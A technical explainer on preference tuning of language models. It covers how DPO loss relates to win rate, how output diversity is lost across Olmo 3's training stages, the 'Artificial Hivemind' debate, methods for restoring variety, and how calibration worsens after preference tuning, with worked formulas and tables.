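For the 60-to-40 pair, with a beta of 1 and equal starting probabilities, the loss is lowest, at 0.67, when the model gives the preferred response 60% of the time. A model that gives it 90% of the time has a loss of 0.98, because its probabilities imply that 90% of raters prefer that response when only 60% do. Yet this model has the higher win rate against the reference model, at 54% compared with 51%.

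RLHF optimises a quantity more directly related to the win rate, but its results were still unreliable in Zhang and Ranganath's experiments. They tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on two datasets with 72 combinations of settings for RLHF and related methods. Win rates against the starting model ranged from 34% to 70%, and neither a smaller beta nor a perfect judge consistently raised them. How well the optimisation succeeded mattered more than the choice of objective. DPO came close to its expected win rate when beta was high and fell short when beta was low.

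Chen and colleagues tracked the loss, ranking accuracy and win rate during DPO training and found that DPO rarely corrects a wrong ranking. When a Pythia model's validation loss reached its minimum, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the model initially ranked wrongly. The loss fell mostly because margins widened on pairs that the model already ranked correctly.

They also derived how low the loss must fall before a ranking changes. If the reference model makes the rejected response $e^c$ times as likely as the chosen one, the loss on that pair has to drop below $-\log \sigma(\beta c)$. The loss starts at 0.69, and at a beta of 0.1 it must drop below 0.31 for $c = 10$ and 0.007 for $c = 50$. A ratio of $e^{50}$ is plausible for responses of a few hundred tokens, because small differences per token add up.

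Early in training, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together. As the model moved further from the reference model, ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell, even though the loss on held-out pairs was still improving. Chen and colleagues suspect that widening the margin had begun to damage the general writing ability the model acquired in pretraining. They trained on a single dataset and measured win rates on 500 responses, so the decline may start at a different point in other settings.

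Zhang and Ranganath therefore advise developers to choose between saved versions of a DPO model by win rate rather than validation loss. This avoids selecting a version whose responses have become worse, but it does not guard against sharpening, which can itself raise the win rate.

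## Output diversity

A win rate doesn't reflect the diversity of a model's responses, so developers have to measure diversity separately. This requires several responses per prompt from each model, while a win rate requires only one. The result also depends on which differences the metric counts, so a model can become more diverse by one metric and less diverse by another.

### On one prompt and across prompts

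Variety on one prompt is how much a model's responses differ when it answers the same request repeatedly, and variety across prompts is how much its responses to different requests differ. A model can have either without the other. For example, a model that gives one fixed response per prompt may still cover a wide range across prompts. If a model invents a new plot every time but names every heroine Elara, a publisher who receives thousands of its stories will notice the repetition, though someone who asks for a single story won't.

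Character names are a convenient test of variety across prompts because they are easy to count. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, had 20 language models write stories in four languages. With ordinary prompting, two characters drawn at random from a model's stories had the same name 7.3% of the time on average. A model that chose each name at random, with equal probability, from a list of 14 would produce matches about as often.

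Researchers also distinguish variety in wording, meaning and logic. "Time is a river" and "the hours flow past like a stream" share few words but express the same idea, so they add lexical variety but little semantic variety. "The minimum wage should rise" and "the minimum wage should not rise" share a subject and almost all their words but contradict each other, so they differ logically.

### How the metrics work

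The simplest lexical metric counts distinct n-grams, where an n-gram is a run of *n* consecutive words or tokens. The responses "time is a river" and "time is a thief" contain six two-word runs between them, of which four are distinct, so the ratio is 4/6, or 0.67. Longer texts get lower ratios because common phrases recur. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, use a version that corrects for this:

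$$\mathrm{EAD}_n = \frac{U}{V\left(1 - \left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^{T}\right)}.$$

Here $U$ is the number of distinct n-grams in the responses, $T$ is the total number, and $V$ is the model's vocabulary size. The denominator is the expected number of distinct items in $T$ random draws from $V$ equally likely ones.

Semantic metrics use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes from texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. Embedding distance is one minus the cosine similarity, averaged over all pairs of responses to a prompt. To measure logical variety, a classifier estimates whether each response implies or contradicts another. The score is 0 when all the responses imply one another, 1 when none implies or contradicts another, and above 1 when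 contradictions outweigh implications.

These averages have no natural unit. An effective number of outputs is easier to interpret, and the usual version comes from entropy. If distinct responses have shares $p_1, p_2, \dots$, it is

$$N = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big).$$

Suppose a model gives one answer 80% of the time and two others 10% each. The entropy is $-(0.8 \log 0.8 + 0.2 \log 0.1) \approx 0.64$, so the effective number of answers is $e^{0.64}$, or about 1.9. By this measure, the model has slightly less variety than one that gives two answers equally often. The formula based on the chance that two draws match gives $1/(0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01)$, or about 1.5, because it gives rare answers less weight. Both formulas give 3 for three equally common answers, but their results are not comparable when the shares are unequal. Different distributions can also have the same effective number.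 Two answers with shares of 66% and 34% also give about 1.9 under the entropy formula.

The entropy formula requires sorting responses into groups first, but the Vendi score does not. For $K$ responses, it takes the table of all pairwise cosine similarities, divides it by $K$, and applies the entropy formula to the resulting table's eigenvalues, which measure how much of the variety lies in each independent direction. If every pair of responses is either identical or unrelated, the result equals the entropy-based number. If two responses have a similarity of 0.8, the eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1, and the score is about 1.4.

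A Vendi score can differ from the number of distinct ideas in a set of outputs. Sixteen stories with different plots would score about 2.7 if every pair had a similarity of 0.8.

### Where Olmo 3 loses variety

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2024) is an early study of preference tuning. According to the summary by Skobelev and colleagues, it found that RLHF made summaries less varied, both for a single prompt and across prompts, on several lexical and semantic metrics. It found no meaningful difference in variety for instruction following, so the effect appeared to depend on the task.

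Some later papers attributed the loss of diversity to SFT, and others to DPO or the reward. Karouzos and colleagues suspected that the training data mattered as much as the method. They studied 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, whose developers released a checkpoint after every training stage. One of the 13 is the base model, and the other 12 belong to three lineages.

- Think models learn to write out their reasoning before answering. Their SFT data consist of about 2.3 million examples from only two teacher models. DPO and reinforcement learning follow.
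- Instruct models answer directly. Their training starts from the Think model after SFT, adds about 2.2 million SFT examples from a wider range of sources, and then also continues with DPO and reinforcement learning.
- RL-Zero models go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. Six checkpoints cover different kinds of reward.

For each of 15 tasks, the researchers sampled 16 responses per prompt at a temperature of 0.6, usually for 500 prompts. The tasks covered summarisation, code, reasoning, instruction following, creative writing and questions on which people hold different values. They removed the written reasoning before measuring, so the results describe final answers. The table gives the change in embedding distance at each stage as a percentage of the base model's distance, averaged over the tasks.

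| Lineage | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Retained at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The two lineages that went through every stage, Think and Instruct, ended with about the same variety but lost it at different points. DPO had a small effect on the Think models partly because they had little variety left, but it also removed a smaller share of what remained, about a tenth compared with more than a third in the Instruct models. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that once a model has narrowed, the chosen and rejected responses are both close to its usual output, so DPO has little difference to amplify. They did not test this explanation, and the two lineages were also trained on different preference pairs.

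The Instruct models start from the Think model after SFT, which had 38% of the base model's variety. SFT on broader data raised this to 62%, so narrowing from SFT is at least partly reversible. Because one lineage is a retrained version of the other, comparing them does not cleanly isolate the effect of the data.

Averages hide large differences between tasks. On summaries of news articles from the XSum dataset, DPO cut the Instruct model's embedding distance from 0.282 to 0.083. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, DPO raised it from 0.105 to 0.141, and reinforcement learning then lowered it to 0.078.

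To test whether writing out the reasoning causes the narrowing, the researchers also made Think models answer without it. They conclude that this never restores variety, but their summarisation results are less clear. On summaries of forum posts, the final Think model's embedding distance doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. The quality of its summaries fell sharply on another dataset, so some of the added variety may come from worse summaries. Suppressing the reasoning changed little on most other tasks.

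### Better stories that resemble one another

Win rate and variety conflicted most clearly in creative writing. On prompts from WritingPrompts, the base model's 16 stories had an average Vendi score of 6.9. The final Think and Instruct models scored about 2.6, a drop of more than 60% in the effective number of outputs. Yet both had win rates above 97% against the base model, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge, so the drop could not be seen from win rate alone.

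RL-Zero models kept nearly all of the base model's variety on this task but won only about half their comparisons with it. None of their rewards concerned creative writing.

Preference tuning caused only a small part of this loss. In the Instruct models, embedding distance fell from 0.540 to 0.202, with SFT accounting for 78% of the fall and DPO for 15%. In the Think models, the shares were 88% and 10%. The win rate above 97% also reflects all the training stages together. It was measured against a base model with no instruction training, so some of that model's variety probably came from text that was barely a story. Karouzos and colleagues treat model judgments of creative work as supplementary evidence.

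A lexical metric would have led to the opposite conclusion. The Think model's score for distinct n-grams rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Its stories became more similar even though their wording became more varied. The logical variety score remained above 1, so the plots still differed.

### When less variety is a gain

Some of a base model's variety consists of mistakes. If the base model gives nine different wrong answers to an arithmetic problem and the tuned model gives the right one every time, the loss of variety is an improvement. On six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured embedding distance both over all responses and over the correct ones alone.

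Suppose the distance between a base model's responses is 0.30 across all of them and 0.20 across the correct ones, and that both fall to 0.10 after tuning. The total loss of diversity is 0.20. Half of that loss, 0.10, also appears among correct answers, so it is real narrowing. The other half comes from removing errors.

Reduced variety among correct answers accounted for 83% of the diversity loss on an instruction-following test, 57% to 64% on mathematics, 38% on one programming benchmark and less than 10% on another. The comparison requires at least two correct responses per prompt. A base model often produces fewer than two on hard prompts, so these shares may reflect easy prompts more than hard ones.

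Repeated sampling helps less when a model's outputs have really narrowed. A common technique is majority voting, which samples many answers and takes the most frequent. On GSM8K with 16 samples, voting added 24 points to the base model's 56% accuracy, but only 0.4 points to the Think model's 93%. A single attempt by the Think model was still much more accurate than the base model's vote, which reached about 80%. A fairer comparison uses two models with the same accuracy. On algebra problems, an RL-Zero model and the Think model without its reasoning both got about 49% right. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as varied, and voting raised its accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 for the Think model.

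The number of samples can also change which model scores higher. On the programming benchmark HumanEval, the Think model solved 87.7% of problems on the first attempt and the Instruct model 81.2%. With 16 attempts, the Instruct model solved 98.2% and the Think model 95.7%. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, choosing the most frequent answer across samples lowered every model's accuracy because that answer was often the misconception. Agreement among near-identical samples is weak evidence that an answer is right, which also affects uncertainty estimates based on that agreement.

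*Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) is more favourable to preference tuning. According to Karouzos and colleagues, it found that preference-tuned models retain more diversity than others when only high-quality outputs are counted. This may be because better models produce more good responses. Suppose that in 16 attempts, a base model produces four good responses, all different, and a tuned model produces twelve, made up of six pairs of near-duplicates. The tuned model repeats itself more but gives six distinct good responses instead of four.

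*Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a metric that rewards this. The metric is the effective number of successful solutions divided by the number of attempts, which gives 0.25 for the base model in the example and 0.375 for the tuned one.

The Olmo 3 results don't fit this explanation. On most of the tasks with checkable answers, the tuned models had between 1.3 and 1.6 effective correct outputs, fewer than the base model's 1.7, even though many more of their answers were correct. Whether tuning increases the number of distinct good responses therefore seems to depend on the model and the task. A request for a story allows many more distinct good answers than a problem with one dominant method.

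### The Artificial Hivemind and its baseline

Switching from a repetitive model to another helps a user only if the models differ. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Artificial Hivemind* that they often don't. They collected 26,000 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and had more than 70 models answer 100 of them 50 times each, at a temperature of 1.

In 79% of cases, the average cosine similarity between one model's responses to a prompt was above 0.8. The average between different models' responses ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Responses to unrelated prompts had similarities of only 0.1 to 0.2. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models produced the same motto for a social media page, word for word. Asked for a metaphor about time, 25 models gave responses that appeared to form two clusters when plotted, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

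Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that this comparison is weak evidence. Any two sensible answers to one question share a topic, a vocabulary and often a format, so they will be more similar than answers to unrelated questions, such as a blurb for an invented religion and a paragraph about oxygen. A better baseline is the similarity between responses to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor.

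They measured this baseline on the original models' responses in two ways. For 50 prompts, an algorithm grouped the embeddings into clusters, and the researchers compared responses from different clusters. For 15 prompts, a language model labelled each response's main idea from its text. The median similarity between responses with different ideas was 0.72 by the first method and 0.70 by the second. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8, the level that Jiang and colleagues had treated as a sign of convergence.

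Jiang and colleagues reported that 61% of same-prompt pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas, so the convergence is real by this measure but smaller than the original comparison implied. Schaeffer's baseline may itself be too strict, because it comes from model responses and includes any style that all the models share.

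The claim about two clusters is less well supported, although the reanalysis does not show that the models are diverse. Of the original responses, 90% compared time to a river and only 3% compared it to weaving. Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 new responses from 15 more recent models, and 81% of these used a river. The effective number of metaphors was 6.2 when responses that listed several were included, but 1.9 among the 617 responses that committed to one. Time was also among the least diverse of the 12 topics they tested, which made it an unusually favourable example for showing that models respond alike.

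Neither study has a human baseline. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a group of human writers might also use the comparison often. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human responses from crowd workers but suspected that language models had written most of them. The studies also don't compare the finished models with their base models, so they can't show how much of the similarity comes from preference tuning.

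### Models that are too varied

A model can also be too varied when human responses are the standard. Skobelev and colleagues divide the chance that two responses from a model match by the chance that two human responses do. Suppose people split 80 to 20 between two answers. Two people then agree with probability 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. If a model splits 95 to 5, two of its responses match with probability of about 0.91, so the ratio is 1.33 and the model is too uniform. A 60 to 40 split gives a probability of 0.52 and a ratio of 0.76, which means the model is too varied.

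A test of four small instruction-tuned models on programming problems measured the similarity of program structures instead of counting exact matches. The ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models varied more than human programmers and others less. On three opinion surveys, three of the four models were too uniform, with ratios from 1.6 to 2.9.

The researchers also prove that the difference between the two matching probabilities can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model's. If the divergence is 0.01, the probabilities differ by at most 0.1. A model that imitates people closely enough must therefore produce responses about as varied as theirs. Preference tuning doesn't aim to imitate a distribution of responses, so it has no such guarantee.

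### Contested questions

On questions where people disagree, a narrow model can present one view as if it were the only one. In the Olmo 3 study, the Think model lost 78% of its embedding distance on PRISM, a set of prompts about contested values. Its responses still contradicted one another on balance, while the Instruct model's did not. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether the Think model's contradictions reflected different points of view or inconsistency.

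Survey questions allow a more exact test because the distribution of human answers is known. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o to answer 100 questions from American opinion surveys in the role of 100 different people. They measured error by total variation distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap at all. The simulated answers had an error of 0.46, compared with 0.22 when GPT-4o estimated the distribution of answers in a single response.

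GPT-4o therefore contained better information about public opinion than its sampled answers showed. In a smaller test, the researchers ran each combination of person and question 50 times, and the model gave the same answer every time for 57% of the combinations. A real person might also answer consistently, so this repetition is not a fault in itself, but the simulated population as a whole was too uniform.

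The problem grew at each stage of training in an earlier Olmo model, OLMo-2, which was tested on simpler tasks such as imitating a fair coin. The average error was 0.24 for the base model, 0.32 after SFT, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after reinforcement learning. DPO added about as much error as SFT. The instruction-tuned version of Mistral 7B, which its developers describe as trained by SFT without RLHF, also had a much larger error than its base model, so preference tuning is not the only cause.

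### What the remedies cost

Adding variety to a model's responses lowers its win rate only to the extent that the added responses are worse, so a good way to increase diversity is to add responses that are nearly as good as the favourite.

Raising the temperature is a poor way to increase output diversity. It makes unlikely tokens more probable at every step, and a few bad ones can ruin a long response. In experiments by Slocum and colleagues, stories from a DPO model at a temperature of 1.4 contained strings of meaningless characters. The temperature needed can also exceed the highest available setting. Jang and colleagues found cases in which GPT-4o favoured one answer so strongly that a 70-to-30 split would require a temperature of about 17, when the maximum was 2.

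#### A separate weight for entropy

Slocum and colleagues trained versions of Mistral 7B with their separate entropy weight, $\alpha$, and compared them with DPO models at several temperatures. Win rates on Arena-Hard eventually fell as variety increased, but for a given amount of variety, the new method reduced quality less than raising the temperature did.

Their mathematics results show this drawback more precisely. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K for DPO and for a model with $\alpha$ set 10% above $\beta$. With 128 attempts, a problem counts as solved if any attempt is correct. The last column gives a win rate against the DPO model, calculated from accuracy rather than measured, assuming that a judge prefers a correct answer to a wrong one and calls every other pair a tie.

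| Problems | One attempt: DPO | One attempt: extra entropy | 128 attempts: DPO | 128 attempts: extra entropy | Implied win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 34.2% | 24.3% | 98.8% | 98.4% | 45.1% |
| Medium | 9.0% | 5.8% | 85.3% | 81.1% | 48.4% |
| Hard | 1.4% | 1.2% | 48.8% | 58.3% | 49.9% |

Extra entropy helped only on hard problems with many attempts, where it raised accuracy by almost 10 points. On easy problems, accuracy with a single attempt fell by just as much. Raising a DPO model's temperature to 1.1, which needs no training, achieved more than half of the gain, reaching 54.1% on the hard problems with 128 attempts. When the researchers added a sampling rule that removes very unlikely tokens, DPO did better on the hard GSM8K problems and the new method did better on a harder dataset.

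#### Preference pairs that reward rare successes

Developers can also change the training pairs. Diverse preference optimization (DivPO; Lanchantin et al., 2025) considers rarity as well as quality when selecting responses, so a good but unusual response can become the chosen response in a pair.

Ko and colleagues apply a related idea to agents, models that carry out a task in several steps, such as buying a product from an online shop. An agent that has learned only one route to the product fails if that route is blocked. Their method starts partway through a successful attempt, has a larger model try other actions from there, and records which ones succeed. When two actions both succeed, the training target is the square root of the reference model's odds between them, rather than a preference for one over the other as the winner. If the reference model prefers one successful action by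 9 to 1, the target is 3 to 1. Pairs of a success and a failure still use the DPO loss.

On three sets of tasks, this method combined success rate and variety better than the other methods tested, which included DPO and two adaptations of DivPO. Greater variety did not reduce success. But every task had a clear test of success, and the extra attempts came from a 122-billion-parameter model, much larger than the 1.7-billion-parameter model being trained. Ko and colleagues measured success rates instead of win rates, so their results don't show how a judge would rate rarer responses to open-ended prompts.

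#### Verbalized sampling and other prompts

Verbalized sampling needs no training. The prompt asks the model for several possible responses and a probability for each, and the user or a program then draws one according to those probabilities. Zhang and colleagues, who proposed typicality bias as a cause of narrowing, introduced the method in 2025. Jang and colleagues' prompt for estimating survey answers works the same way, and they found no significant difference in accuracy between the two methods. Their prompt halved the error on survey questions, but it returns one estimate for a population, not separate answers from simulated people. For researchers who need separate answers, varying the question's wording and the order of the options between calls reduced the error by 21%.

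Mozo Quesada and colleagues point out that verbalized sampling has no memory between requests, so it can suggest the same names to thousands of users. They had models write stories with placeholders for the names and then propose several sets of names with probabilities. A program chose a set, favouring names that had rarely appeared before. The chance that two characters shared a name fell from 7.3% to 0.4%. The reduction was 95% with the record of past names and 89% without it, so most of the improvement did not depend on memory. Banning the most common names worked badly because the models overused other names instead and invented more names that no real person has. The full procedure kept the proportion of real names close to its original level but required additional calls to the model.

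Rewording a request takes even less effort. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid the metaphor that most language models would choose. Among responses with an identifiable main idea, the share using the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 to 4.0, but this increase was not statistically significant, and the share of responses with no identifiable idea roughly doubled from 20%. They did not measure quality, so the effect on win rate is unknown. A judge might prefer the more original metaphors or find them obscure.

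## Calibration

Calibration is the agreement between a model's confidence and its accuracy. If a calibrated model gives 100 answers with 70% confidence, about 70 of them are right. An overconfident model is right less often than its confidence implies, and several studies have found overconfidence in preference-tuned models. Overconfidence is related to the loss of output diversity, because a model that puts nearly all its probability on one answer is highly confident in it, even if the answer is wrong.

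A model can be perfectly calibrated without being accurate. For example, a model that picks at random from four options with 25% confidence is right a quarter of the time, so its confidence is correct but its answers are useless. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) compares two models that are both right 90% of the time. If one is less confident when it is wrong, its users know which answers to check, but if the other is equally confident throughout, its users can't use confidence to find its errors. The second model would still be calibrated if its confidence were always 90%, so researchers also measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

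### Three signals of confidence

A model's confidence can mean its token probabilities, a number it states in its response, or the hedging in its wording.

Token probabilities are easiest to use with multiple-choice questions. The researcher asks for a single letter, reads the probabilities of A, B, C and D, and rescales them to sum to 1. If the four letters have probabilities of 0.54, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, they sum to 0.60, and the model's confidence in A is 0.54/0.60, or 90%. For longer answers, researchers can use the probability of the whole text, often adjusted for length, but this measures confidence in a particular wording, and the model splits its probability between wordings of the same answer, such as "Paris" and "The capital is Paris".

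Stated confidence is a number or phrase such as "I am 80% sure", which the model usually writes because the prompt asks for it. Hedging covers words like "probably", expressions of doubt and refusals to answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense stress that one signal can be well calibrated while another is not. Most users see only the text, so stated confidence and hedging matter more to them than token probabilities, which developers can use to decide when a system should look something up or pass a question to a person.

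### ECE and the Brier score

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into groups with similar confidence, often ten groups, and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|.$$

Here $B_m$ is the $m$-th group, $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in it, and $N$ is the total number of answers. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, needs no groups. It is the average squared difference between the confidence $\hat{p}_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

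$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (\hat{p}_i - y_i)^2.$$

Suppose a model gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and 70 are right. All the answers fall into one confidence group, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is |0.70 − 0.90| = 0.20. Each right answer adds $(0.9 - 1)^2 = 0.01$ to the Brier sum and each wrong one adds $(0.9 - 0)^2 = 0.81$, so the Brier score is (70 × 0.01 + 30 × 0.81)/100 = 0.25. Lower is better for both measures.

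The table compares this model with two others that also get 70 answers right. The last column gives the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 means confidence doesn't help find errors.

| Confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on all 100 answers | 20% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
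| 70% on all 100 answers | 0% | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 90% on 50 answers (45 right), 50% on the other 50 (25 right) | 0% | 0.17 | 0.74 |

ECE doesn't distinguish the last two models, although only the last one is less confident when it is wrong. The Brier score does, because it falls both when confidence matches accuracy and when confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A low Brier score can also reflect high accuracy, so telling what has changed requires both measures.

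ECE also depends on how the researcher groups the answers, and small groups inflate it. If a perfectly calibrated model gives ten answers with 50% confidence, chance alone produces an average gap of about 12 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. With 200 answers in the group, the average gap is about 3 points.

### What a judge misses

A judge sees the text of a response but not its token probabilities. Suppose a developer doubles all of a model's logits, the scores that determine its token probabilities. The most probable token at each step stays the same, so at a temperature of 0 the altered model gives the same responses as the original. The two models then have equal win rates against any opponent and with any judge, but their calibration differs. If the original had 70% confidence in one of four options and 10% in each of the others, the altered model has 94% confidence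 in the same option. If such answers are right 70% of the time, the original has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero and the altered model has an ECE of 24%.

A judge can see the confidence stated in a response, but can't tell from a single response whether that confidence is calibrated. A perfectly calibrated model is wrong on 30% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence, so one such error is not evidence of miscalibration. To measure calibration, an evaluator has to collect many answers, group them by stated confidence and use an answer key to check whether each group's accuracy matches its confidence. A win rate averages one verdict per comparison, without grouping answers by confidence.

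Unlike ECE, the Brier score is an average of scores for individual answers, so a judge with an answer key could use it to score the confidence stated in a single response. Preference judges usually have no answer key, and they are asked only which response is better.

Judges can see hedging, so it can raise or lower a model's win rate. Suppose two models give the same 100 answers, 70 of them right. One is always assertive, while the other hedges on 30 answers, 20 of which are wrong. Judges call each of the 70 pairs without hedging a tie, which counts as half a win. A judge who knows the answers and prefers hedging only on the wrong ones gives the hedging model 20 wins and 10 losses, for a win rate of 55%. A judge who always prefers assertive wording gives it 30 losses, for a win rate of 35%, even though the hedging carries the same information.

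### The preference for confident wording

Raters appear to favor assertive answers. Zhou and colleagues examined preference datasets in 2024 and found that human annotators were biased against text that expressed uncertainty. In the same year, Leng, Huang and colleagues reported in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* that reward models tended to give higher scores to responses with high stated confidence, regardless of quality. If annotators reject hedged responses, both RLHF and DPO train the language model to avoid them.

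Annotators may have had good reasons for the bias against hedging in the data. Hedged responses may be vaguer or more often wrong, and a model that hedges on everything gives users no useful signal. The result for reward models is more worrying because it did not depend on response quality.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense summarise research in which people tended to accept wrong answers that sounded confident and to double-check correct ones that sounded hesitant. They add that most benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, so guessing can only raise a model's score. An evaluation that combines such benchmarks with a win rate may therefore reward overconfidence in both measures.

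### Before and after preference tuning

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 contains the best-known early evidence that post-training can worsen calibration. It plotted confidence against accuracy on multiple-choice questions for the base model and for the model after RLHF. The base model's curve lay close to the diagonal, where confidence equals accuracy, and the tuned model's curve departed from it. The comparison covered one model at only two points in its training, so it couldn't show how much each stage between them contributed to the change.

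Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, studied the change in open models. They tracked ECE in a Tulu version of Llama 3.1 8B through pretraining, SFT and DPO, and found significant overconfidence after DPO. They attribute this to preference collapse, arguing that a model that has learned to put nearly all its probability on one of two responses also puts nearly all of it on one letter in a multiple-choice question, whether or not that answer is correct.

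Their remedy is a further round of supervised training, which they call calibration-aware fine-tuning. They trained each model for five passes over 3,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, the medical set MedMCQA and the science set OpenBookQA, computing the loss only on the answer letter. The table shows ECE on 2,000 held-out questions from the same sets, and the AlpacaEval win rate against GPT-4o.

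| Model | ECE before | ECE after | Win rate before | Win rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Tulu | 19.5% | 2.4% | 21.4% | 22.6% |
| Vicuna 7B | 14.2% | 3.8% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 15.6% | 5.4% | 24.2% | 22.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 20.1% | 6.5% | 26.0% | 26.8% |

The fine-tuning removed 65% to 88% of the calibration error and raised accuracy by 1 to 4 points. The win rates moved by at most 1.3 points, too little to rule out chance with 805 prompts, so a developer who looked only at these win rates could not have told the badly calibrated models from the repaired ones.

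Direct comparisons between the original and repaired versions were less even. The repaired OLMo 2 beat the original 62% to 38%, while the repaired Vicuna and Mistral models lost slightly, with win rates of about 46% and 47%. Xiao and colleagues describe these results as statistical parity, but the OLMo 2 result is about seven standard errors from 50%. Fine-tuning evidently changed some of OLMo 2's responses as well as its confidence, even though its win rate against GPT-4o fell.

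The researchers chose the four models partly because they were poorly calibrated, and found that Meta's official Llama 3.1 8B was reasonably well calibrated in their tests. They also count Vicuna as an RLHF model, although they say its developers tuned it on about 125,000 user-shared conversations, which is supervised training. Its ECE of 14% may therefore have a cause other than preference tuning. The results show that preference-tuned models can be badly miscalibrated on multiple-choice questions, but not how often this happens.

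### When calibration can be restored

Xiao and colleagues also offer a theory of when a model can regain calibration without losing accuracy. They define a target model as the most accurate model with an ECE of zero, and call its accuracy the threshold. Models below the threshold are in the calibratable regime and can reach zero ECE without losing accuracy, while those above it are in the non-calibratable regime and by definition can't reach zero.

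To limit how large the error needs to be, they measure the distance between a model's confidence and the target's:

$$\mathrm{TCE} = \mathbb{E}_x\, \frac{1}{k} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \big|p^*_j(x) - \hat{p}_j(x)\big|.$$

Here $k$ is the number of options, $\hat{p}_j(x)$ is the model's confidence in option $j$, and $p^*_j(x)$ is the target's. They prove that this distance is never smaller than classwise ECE, a version of ECE that covers the confidence in every option, not just the chosen one. They also prove that for any accuracy, some model with that accuracy has a distance from the target of at most twice the difference between their accuracies. If the threshold is 60%, for example, some model with 70% accuracy has a classwise ECE of at most 0.20, though badly trained models can have larger errors.

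The experiments appear consistent with this. When the researchers also trained the models to predict the text of the questions, accuracy on held-out questions rose much further, from 62% to 83% for the Tulu model. ECE then stayed at 9% instead of 2.4%, even with an extra loss term that penalised miscalibration. Most of the accuracy gain was specific to the training sets. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions outside the training data, the Tulu model's accuracy rose by only about 2 points.

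The theory doesn't determine where the threshold lies, and the researchers leave that open. The threshold also can't be a general limit on ECE, because a model that is right 83% of the time could assign 83% probability to its chosen option on every question and have an ECE of zero with no loss of accuracy. The regimes are better understood as a description of what this kind of training achieved.

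Their own ablation also casts doubt on the extra loss term. For three of the four models, the term left ECE practically unchanged at 9% to 10% and lowered accuracy by 3 to 8 points. For Vicuna, it cut ECE from 12.2% to 4.7%, but accuracy fell from 83% to 60%. Training on the calibration term alone brought ECE close to zero by making the models guess at random, with about 25% accuracy.

### Supervised and preference training on the same data

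An ordinary pipeline uses different data at each stage, so it is hard to tell whether the method or the data causes miscalibration. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) trained Qwen3-4B separately with SFT, DPO and group relative policy optimization (GRPO), using the same data and 1,600 steps each time. GRPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm that rewards an answer for scoring better than other answers to the same prompt.

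The researchers used seven tasks, including commonsense questions, mathematics and trivia. For tasks with fixed options, they derived confidence from the option's probability. For the others, they had the model answer, then asked it "Is this answer correct?" and used the probability of "Yes" relative to "No". The table gives averages over the seven tasks.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
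| None (starting model) | 78.2% | 16.3% | 0.806 |
| SFT | 82.0% | 3.4% | 0.879 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 11.7% | 0.785 |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.6% | 13.5% | 0.809 |

SFT produced by far the best calibration. Xie and colleagues attribute this to the SFT loss, which is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. The DPO loss depends only on how the model's probabilities compare with the reference model's, so minimizing it does not push the model to match those frequencies.

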